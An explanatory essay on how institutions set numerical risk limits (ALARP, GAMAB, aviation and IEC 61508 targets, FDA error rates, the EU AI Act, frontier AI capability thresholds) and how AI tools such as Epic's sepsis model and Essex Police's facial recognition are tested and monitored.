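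HSE lists as a fallacy the belief that ALARP means continually rising standards, so the nuclear industry seems to have drifted away from the principle as written. In one strange result, the developer of a reactor design added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. ALARP also doesn't count the harm of building nothing. The Taskforce estimates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by displacing gas, but a safety inspector can't take this into account.

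The Taskforce also wants to abolish the test of gross disproportion and require only what is "proportionate". The proposal has some legal support. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim from before the 1974 Act, and in 2011 the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The replacement test came from the law firm Burges Salmon. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) writes for the firm that the Taskforce's wording is "substantively identical" to the firm's own, and that the change has important implications well beyond nuclear power.

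The dose objective is good evidence that one number needs revising, but weak evidence against the *Edwards* test, which applies to every building site and factory in the country. The government could correct the dose objectives without changing the test. *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, adds that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging what is proportionate, in an industry where failure could be catastrophic.

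Ministers supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, including one that the government itself should define tolerable risk for nuclear power. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further and proposed dropping its own 50-year-old version of the principle, "as low as reasonably achievable". In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says the principle is fair, but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures and left "reasonable" ambiguous.

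### No worse than the last one

French railway engineers avoid putting a monetary value on lives by comparing a new system with an existing one. Their principle is *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good". A 2003 French decree applies it to metros and trams. The designer of a new line finds a comparable line, calculates its deaths and injuries per passenger-kilometre, and shows that the new line should do no worse.

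The word *globalement* gives the designer some freedom, because only overall safety has to match the existing system's. A driverless metro has nobody in the cab to notice a coat caught in a door, but it can still pass if automatic control prevents enough collisions to make up for that. GAMAB allows this even if the passengers whose coats get caught are not the ones saved from collisions.

GAMAB sets no numerical limit of its own and instead uses the existing system's level of risk as the standard. This works for French railways, which are safe and keep good records, but it would work badly for cars. Roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and a fleet of driverless cars that killed the same number would satisfy the principle. GAMAB also cannot be applied to a system that has no predecessor.

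### One in a billion

Aviation regulators use a fixed limit of one in a billion per flight hour for the probability of a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit, which comes from 1988 US guidance, as an example of what AI developers lack.

Aviation regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from accident records, with some rounding. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such failures together, which required new aircraft to be no worse than existing ones. They then assumed, quite arbitrarily, that an airliner had about 100 possible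 catastrophic system failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by flying. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components, and the result depends on whether they assume those failures are independent. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply, both will fail about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit.

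The limit also depends on how severe the engineers think a failure would be. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. A major failure is allowed to occur once in 100,000 hours, so this classification relaxed the requirement by a factor of 10,000. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had not adequately considered how pilots would react when several alarms went off at once.

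Factories and chemical plants use a more general scheme from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Protection needed occasionally: chance of failing when needed | Protection in constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
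| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

To choose a level, engineers start from the risk without protection. Imagine a petrol tank that would overflow once in ten years. One overflow in ten would ignite, and a particular operator is close enough to be killed a fifth of the time. The operator's yearly risk is

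0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

This is twice HSE's limit for workers. If the company wants the risk from this one hazard to be no more than 1 in 100,000, since the operator faces other hazards, it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. An automatic shut-off valve that fails no more than once in 200 overflows would do that, and it falls within SIL 2.

The company could also install a decision-support tool, such as an alarm that warns the control room, where someone decides whether to close the tank by hand. If the alarm and the person together prevent nine overflows in ten, they reduce the risk by a factor of 10. The automatic valve then has to reduce it only by a further factor of 20, for which SIL 1 is enough.

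This saving is real only if the alarm and the valve fail independently. In December 2005, a tank gauge stuck at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The control-room alarms relied on that gauge, so they never sounded. The separate switch that should have cut off the flow also failed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

Software doesn't fit this scheme well. A valve wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development methods for software at each level, but following them does not establish a failure rate. AI tools do have measured error rates, though these can be high. The face-matching software that missed 11% of listed people in the National Physical Laboratory's trials would fall just short of SIL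 1 if it were used as a safety device.

### A different standard for each disease

A drug trial can also produce false positives, where a useless drug passes by luck, and false negatives, where a good drug fails. The US Food and Drug Administration conventionally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whether the drug is meant for a mild condition or a fatal one. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat questioned this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019).

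They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

(chance the drug is useless × false positive rate × harm of approving a useless drug) + (chance it works × false negative rate × harm of rejecting a good one)

They estimated the harms from American data on the death and disability each disease causes, and also counted the patients whom a trial exposes to an unproven drug. By their estimates, the conventional false positive rate is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. The best rate for that disease was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the convention. The conventional rate is slightly too lax for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly and had a best rate between 1.2% and 1.5%.

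Accepting a higher risk of approving useless drugs for deadly diseases follows the same reasoning as setting alarm thresholds. A dying patient with no other treatment loses less from a useless drug than from never getting a good one. This seems sound, but the result depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs for a deadly cancer, and the trials pass 90% of those that work and 27.8% of those that don't. If 50 of the drugs work, 45 good ones and about 14 useless ones reach patients. If only 10 work, patients get 9 good drugs and 25 useless ones, and doctors can't tell which are which. Companies would also have less reason to develop good drugs if mediocre ones passed more easily. A regulator that varies its error rates needs a way to withdraw drugs that turn out not to work.

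### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools for medicine, recruitment and policing. Under Article 9, a provider must identify its system's risks and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", though the duty covers only risks it can reasonably address through design or by informing users. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand.

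Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Declaring a figure is useful, but a provider that can choose the denominator will be tempted to pick the one that gives the smaller error rate.

The Act as adopted set two start dates for these duties: August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as policing and recruitment, and August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duties apply to a particular system yet depends on that amendment.

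The EU AI Act requires providers to set numerical thresholds but does not specify how strict those thresholds must be. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) anticipated this problem in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, while the law was still a draft. The Commission's original text would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Taken literally, this requirement could never be fully met, because a provider can always add another safeguard.

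The Commission had already insisted on such a rule for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers weigh costs as ALARP does, and said they must reduce risk without regard to economics. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk". Manufacturers went on considering costs, and some consultants advised them to do so in a separate document, so the rule made their actual reasoning harder to inspect.

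Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that in practice certifiers fall back on the "state of the art", which tends to mean whatever the leading companies do. They give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. If the state of the art is whatever Google does, commercial competition can lower the legal standard without any legislator deciding to do so.

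They would prefer a test of reasonableness, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the system's usefulness. By that test, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would be unreasonable, although it would save lives. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, since it allows cost to count but gives more weight to safety. They concede that commercial providers will be inclined to settle doubts in their own favour, and that "as far as possible" at least signals that the regulator is serious. To address this, they propose that regulators and affected people help decide what is acceptable.

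The final Act adopted only part of this. The final provision uses the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but leaves out Parliament's proposal that risks be "*reasonably* judged" acceptable, with outside experts and affected people involved where relevant. For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance.

### Capability in place of risk

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly do not state a risk limit. They instead use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. A typical threshold is the ability to seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

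This is understandable. The airliner figure came from millions of hours of accident records, and nobody has such records for AI-assisted attacks or for loss of control over an AI system. A petrol tank also has one purpose and one location, whereas millions of people use a general-purpose model for purposes its developer can't list. But the developer can test what a model can do before releasing it.

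The expected number of deaths from weapons made with a model's help depends on the model's capability, but also on how many people want to make such weapons, whether they can get the materials, and how well the safeguards work. If a developer gives a model to 50 vetted laboratories and then puts it on the internet for anyone to download, the risk changes greatly even though the model's capability stays the same.

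Safety-critical industries express risk as severity multiplied by likelihood in a specified setting. Ziosi and colleagues' main objection to capability thresholds is that they show a harm is possible but leave out much of what determines how likely it is, so a developer has trouble justifying why a given safeguard is enough. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harms such as discrimination, which don't depend on a model being unusually capable. Some companies won't release a model that crosses a threshold, while others move to a higher level of security. Many leave out the safety margin for test errors that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. In American aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure.

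*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) suggests combining the two approaches. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds in day-to-day decisions. The risk estimates would be rough, but outsiders could see what the capability thresholds were meant to achieve, which seems clearly better than having thresholds with no stated purpose.

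Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This makes sense because withholding a model that only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library prevents very little harm. But choosing the baseline is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

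When each model is compared only with its predecessor, risk can rise a lot over several releases without any single release failing the test. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 20% to its predecessor's risk. After five releases, the risk could be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times, its starting level. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and comparing models with competitors' can make it worse, because companies can use one another's risky releases to justify their own.

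GAMAB resembles marginal risk but avoids this fault because it permits no increase in risk. If each new railway is at least as safe as the last, the risk per kilometre travelled can't rise. A developer could adopt the same rule, or keep comparing its models with the world as it was on a fixed date. Neither approach would limit the total risk from many companies releasing many models, which no single company can control.

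### Whether to state the number

HSE says its limits are guidelines for people to interpret "with commonsense", and there is a good case for keeping them as guidelines. The gas deaths and the Lyme Bay accident were both within the limits, and it was still reasonable to act. Some harms, such as the humiliation of a wrongful stop, have no obvious unit. An estimate like one in a billion can look much more certain than the assumptions behind it. Once a regulator publishes a figure, people may aim at it instead of thinking, as the nuclear industry did with its dose objective.

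The argument for stating a number starts with the fact that the institution already has one. A hospital that declines to spend £1 million on a device that would save one life has limited what it will pay to save a life, even if nobody wrote the limit down. Keeping the figure private prevents the people at risk from objecting and doesn't make the decision more humane. It can also be wasteful. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes regulators who say a design is "not good enough" but won't say what would be, and companies that then build far more than they need because arguing seems riskier. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for lighter earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

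On balance, institutions should publish their risk limit and the assumptions behind it, and publicly explain any departure from it. Elected politicians have the best claim to choose the limit, since it depends on what risks society will tolerate, but they should set it in advance and leave individual cases to an independent regulator. 39 Essex Chambers warn that ministers who give regulators "strategic direction" could influence decisions that are supposed to be about safety. A fixed public limit offers some protection against that.

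A published limit still needs to be paired with a rule like ALARP. The Met's cameras already produce false alerts at a rate so far below the College of Policing's limit that the limit gives the force no reason to improve. Under ALARP, the Met would also have to take any further precaution against false alerts unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevented.

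## Testing a tool before use and watching it afterwards

A risk limit is of little use unless someone can check whether a tool stays within it. One way to check is to run the tool many times and count the failures. This works for a limit of 1 in 100, but stricter limits need more trials, and the strictest need more than anyone could complete.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is

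(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

If a tool's failure rate is 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A laboratory that runs 300 blood tests without an error can claim an error rate below 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 tests without an error, or about 4,700 tests with one error.

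Showing through flight alone that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours has been met would take three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to do this. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

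A record without failures is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if a system has run for ten years without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another ten without failing.

### Arguing from the design

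Most of regulators' confidence in airliners comes from the design rather than from test hours. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) break the design process into eight steps. Engineers describe the surroundings in which the system will work, including the ways its sensors can fail, and state what the system has to do there. They search for hazards, set safety requirements for them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify that it matches the specification, and set out the whole argument for a reviewer.

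Redundancy is one of the requirements. In a civil aircraft no single fault may cause a catastrophe, so vital parts have backups. Where the main system is too complicated to trust, engineers may add a guard, a much simpler device that checks the main system and overrides it if necessary. A guard on a nuclear reactor can monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows, and shut the reactor down if any of them leaves its safe range, without needing a detailed model of the core.

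Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by engineers failing to verify the aircraft against its specification. The accidents come from earlier steps, when someone overlooks a hazard or writes the wrong requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers hadn't dealt with the effects of a single faulty sensor. Testing against the specification can't catch a mistake like that, because the specification itself is wrong.

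*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For a sepsis alert, the claim might be that it misses no more than one case in ten on a particular hospital's surgical wards, and the evidence might be a test on last year's records. The case would also need evidence or reasoning to show that last year's records are a good guide to next year's patients. A reviewer might ask whether the test counted patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a "defeater", and want the writers of the case to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

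A safety case is useful only if the people who prepare it think carefully about the risks. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must already be safe.

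AI makes several of the steps harder. Engineers normally verify software by understanding how it works, but nobody understands a large neural network in that much detail. Testers therefore rely on random trials and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, which Bloomfield and Rushby think deliver "very low confidence". They recommend putting strong guards around the AI instead. Lee and colleagues add that many institutions build their tools on another company's model, which the company may update without notice. The safety case may then no longer match the tool in use.

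### Readings close to the limit

Every test result has an error margin, so an institution has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when a result falls close to the limit. Speed cameras are a simple example. Suppose a camera has a standard uncertainty of 1 mph, its errors follow the usual bell curve, and the limit is 70 mph. A reading of exactly 70 leaves an even chance that the driver was speeding. To be 95% sure, the police need a reading at least 1.645 standard uncertainties above the limit:

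70 + 1.645 × 1 ≈ 71.6 mph

If a speed meter has an uncertainty of 1 mph, police need a reading of about 72.3 mph to be 99% sure that a driver has broken a 70 mph limit. Guidance from the National Police Chiefs' Council suggests that British police start issuing penalties at 10% above the limit plus 2 mph, which is 79 mph on a motorway, although officers may act at lower speeds. Measurement error could justify only about 2 of those 9 extra mph, and the rest reflects a decision about which drivers are worth pursuing.

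When a manufacturer has to prove that a tool is good enough, the margin of error counts against the manufacturer. The National Physical Laboratory measured the sensitivity of Corsight's face-matching software at 89.3%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives 87.8%, so a regulator that demanded proof of 88% should reject the software. If the regulator instead had to prove that the software fell short of 88%, it would need a measurement below about 86.5%, and the software would stay on the market. For any result between about 86.5% and 89.5%, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

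### A sepsis alert in Michigan

An error margin doesn't help if the tool is used where the cases differ from those in the test, or if the test measured the wrong thing. The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose software holds patients' records at many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about four times out of five. In Michigan the figure was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

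| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

At the hospital's threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already spotted most of the patients it caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated in time.

Part of the gap probably arose because the original model relied partly on doctors' orders for antibiotics, so some of its apparent foresight reflected what doctors already suspected. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). With scores from the whole hospital stay, the area under the curve was a respectable 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before a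 doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was therefore close to useless when an early warning would have been most valuable.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The company overhauled the model in 2022, made it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. This advice is sensible, but it gives each hospital a slightly different tool, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about the version at another.

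A bad result in one setting doesn't always hold in another either. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the original model in a Cleveland emergency department, where both pharmacists and doctors received the alerts. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. Emergency patients arrive before anyone has examined them, so staff can learn more from an alert there than on a ward.

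### Unsafe steps to the right diagnosis

Most tests of diagnostic AI score the final diagnosis, but the decisions that come before it also affect the patient. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department stage by stage. At each stage, AI systems had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether to send the patient home, using only the evidence available by then. Clinicians rated how much harm a sample of these decisions could have done.

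Of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one decision that risked moderate or severe harm. The share was 76% for a set of American admissions and 40% for a set of shorter written cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs on the Chinese cases, and 35% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent.

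The systems worked on old records and treated no patients, so these ratings are opinions about harm that might have followed. When ten annotators judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on which ones were dangerous was only slightly better than chance. A typical run had four or five decisions, so if one decision in four is risky, more than half of all runs will contain at least one. A hospital would need the same figure for its own doctors to judge whether 55% is high.

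Google's Gemma-3-27B reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of its successful runs included a risky decision. A hospital that compared only their final diagnoses could choose the more dangerous tool.

### A certificate for neural networks

Regulators could act on such tests more easily if they had a standard procedure with a pass mark. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes one. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the operating limits, such as how much glare or lens damage a car's camera must cope with. A statistical test then checks whether the tool's failure rate is at or below that maximum.

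The test starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, all within the operating limits, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or can be rescaled to follow one, the tester can calculate how often the network would misclassify such a copy. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a safety margin from a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality. The tool passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

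The normal distribution saves work by letting the tester estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in the sample. Researchers could also calculate the exact answer for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the estimates came within 1% of it. But an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand scores can show that the curve fits well in the middle, but they give almost no evidence about whether it fits that far out. Levy and Perl also report that the scores often don't follow the curve when the input is text with random typing errors. In that case, the authority can narrow the operating limits until the scores fit, or the tester can check every possible input, which is practical only for small problems.

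The safety margin causes more trouble at strict limits. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic emergency brake, with aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and 99% confidence. They give no measured results for it, but they note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer work out the necessary number of pictures in advance:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × limit²)

For a limit of one in a billion, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion pictures, even if the network never makes a mistake. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per picture, and a camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. For a limit of 1 in 100 per picture, the formula requires about 23,000 pictures, which any developer could manage. So the certificate could work for tools with less strict limits than Levy and Perl's example, which is about the hardest they could have picked.

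Levy and Perl say that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, unfamiliar conditions, gradual changes in the surroundings, or fairness. It also doesn't cover ordinary misses, because the test uses only pictures that the network already gets right. A network that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect light could still pass if its results for the other nine were steady, so someone would have to measure those misses separately.

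The best part of the proposal is that the authority makes the value judgment publicly before the test, and that anyone with access to the tool can repeat the test without seeing its inner workings.

### From silent trial to full use

Before staff see any alerts, a hospital can test a tool in a silent trial. The tool scores real patients, and the hospital stores the alerts unseen and later compares them with what happened. Because nobody acts on the alerts, they can't harm patients or change the outcomes they are checked against. Once doctors do act on them, a patient whom the tool flags correctly may get antibiotics early and never become seriously ill, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. A silent trial can't show how staff respond to alerts, which requires a separate test of staff and tool together.

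The hospital can then release the tool in stages, starting with one ward. The rule of three gives a rough size for each stage. If the tool has a fault that harms one patient in 1,000, a stage of 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such case, though staff would still have to recognise it.

Skipping the stages can turn a single fault into a widespread failure. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including some in hospitals and airports. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half. If it had started with a few thousand computers, the fault would not have reached most of its customers.

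After release, staff can monitor the tool with a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. Suppose a sepsis alert normally produces 40 false alarms a week. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3. The hospital draws lines three standard deviations above and below the average, at 59 and 21, and investigates any week outside them. By chance alone, the count would exceed the upper line about once in ten years. A count below the lower line may mean that blood results have stopped reaching the software.

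A chart needs a stopping rule that states in advance what result will suspend the tool, who has authority to suspend it, and what must happen before it is used again. Without one, staff who like the tool can explain away each bad week.

### Nine days in Essex

Essex Police had done little testing of its own when it began using live facial recognition, with software from Corsight, in August 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises deployments, describes two days of trials with police officers as subjects, and American test results that the supplier passed on. Computer Weekly reported that an earlier version of the assessment relied on tests of a different algorithm.

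The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024, after someone loaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the original photograph. The supplier then changed the software to reject such images. The force also replayed the day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of the usual 55, on a scale of 1 to 100, and got alerts for four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. Four of the five live alerts had been correct, so if the four extra matches were also correct, the live system had missed at least half of the people on the watchlist who walked past. Other forces could use this simple method to look for misses.

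The cameras had made one false alert in about 2.3 million faces before they produced three between 18 and 26 August 2025, and the force suspended deployments on the last of those days. The numbers support that decision. The cameras had been scanning about 34,000 faces per deployment, so even with a deployment every day they would have scanned roughly 300,000 in the nine days. At the earlier rate, three or more false alerts in 300,000 faces would happen by chance about once in 3,000 such periods. The earlier rate is uncertain because it comes from a single error, but even if the true rate was nearly five times higher, the chance would be about 3%.

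The force's formal limit would not have helped. The Essex Police (2026) operating procedure, updated in April, keeps the College of Policing's limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, which would have permitted 300 false alerts in those nine days. A stopping rule has to compare the tool with its own normal performance, which may be far better than the limit. For instance, the force could pause whenever it gets two false alerts within 300,000 faces. At the earlier rate, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time in any one stretch of 300,000 faces.

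The procedure also attributes the three false alerts to the quality of the uploaded images "rather than an error in the algorithm". Jennings's details only partly support this. On 18 August the picture was a 1.9-kilobyte file, which the software should have rejected. The previous October's fix was supposed to ensure that, so either it had failed or nobody had checked it properly. On 23 August the picture was of reasonable quality and scored 55.19, just over the threshold. On 26 August it was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and it scored 75.46, so no plausible threshold would have prevented the alert. The force has since raised the minimum face size that the software accepts, both on the watchlist and from the cameras, but a sharp picture from the wrong angle could presumably still get through.

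Accounts also differ on the reason for the pause. Jennings says the force paused after the false alerts, but also lists a pause among the force's responses to a University of Cambridge study that found signs of bias. Essex Police's *Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026) mentions only the study. The regulator, the ICO, says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks" before the ICO's audit. The false alerts and the study may well both have played a part. A written stopping rule would have made the reason clear at the time.

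### Two tests of the same cameras

In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford in February 2025. At the force's threshold, the software recognised 50.7% of the actors on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory got 89% at the same threshold, using footage from London and Cardiff. The laboratory filmed only on bright, sunny days, and Chelmsford in February may not have been as bright, but it's unclear how much of the gap the light explains. The Southend replay fits the Cambridge figure much better than the laboratory's.

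An independent committee that advises Essex on data ethics gave the force good advice (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). It told the force not to ignore either study and suggested that the two teams work out together why their results differed. It also recommended regular retesting in conditions that suit the people of Essex.

The software's recognition rate for people on the watchlist was about ten percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people it misidentified in the study were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Chance would produce four or more out of six about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers wrote that this result was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", although Essex Police says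 that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six errors can't prove a bias, but they are some evidence of one.

Essex Police restarted live facial recognition in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. The police's chief scientific adviser had warned that a higher threshold would miss too many dangerous offenders, and that lowering it to 51 would find only 1.7% more people, which might not justify the extra false alarms. By late July the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert, according to the supplier's figures in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

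By the rule of three, that record supports a false alert rate below about 1 in 118,000, which is well inside the official limit. But it doesn't show that the fixes worked. The force had four false alerts in nearly 2.6 million faces over its first 76 deployments, and at that rate a run of 353,000 faces would have no false alerts 58% of the time, even if the fixes had changed nothing. To show an improvement, the force would need about 1.9 million faces in a row without a false alert. The record also doesn't measure misses, and if the Cambridge figure is right, the cameras still fail to recognise about half of the people the force is looking for.

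### Updates

Corsight says it has improved its algorithm since the Cambridge study and reduced the difference between groups. If so, the published results may come from an older version than the one now in the vans. Most safety-critical industries require retesting and recertification after a change, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. The committee expects AI to need stricter versions of these rules, because both the models and the conditions they operate in keep changing.

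Full recertification after every small improvement would be slow, and a hospital might have to keep using a worse version while it waited. The US Food and Drug Administration has a reasonable compromise for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results the new version must achieve. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates and needs a new application only for changes outside the plan.

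Test material becomes less informative with repeated use. If a developer keeps adjusting its software until it does well on the same footage, its score will rise even if performance on the street doesn't. The 2022 footage from London and Cardiff has already been used to test two companies' products. It is useful for comparing them, but whoever approves updates should also have footage that no developer has seen.

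### Reports from users

The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe before people use it widely, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. Some faults will still be too rare for any trial to reveal. A fault that appears once a year in each of 200 hospitals looks like bad luck at each one, and the pattern shows only if the hospitals pool their reports.

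Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. People who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to come forward. Medicine is beginning to do the same for AI. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), the American patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026, so that healthcare providers can report the risks they come across.

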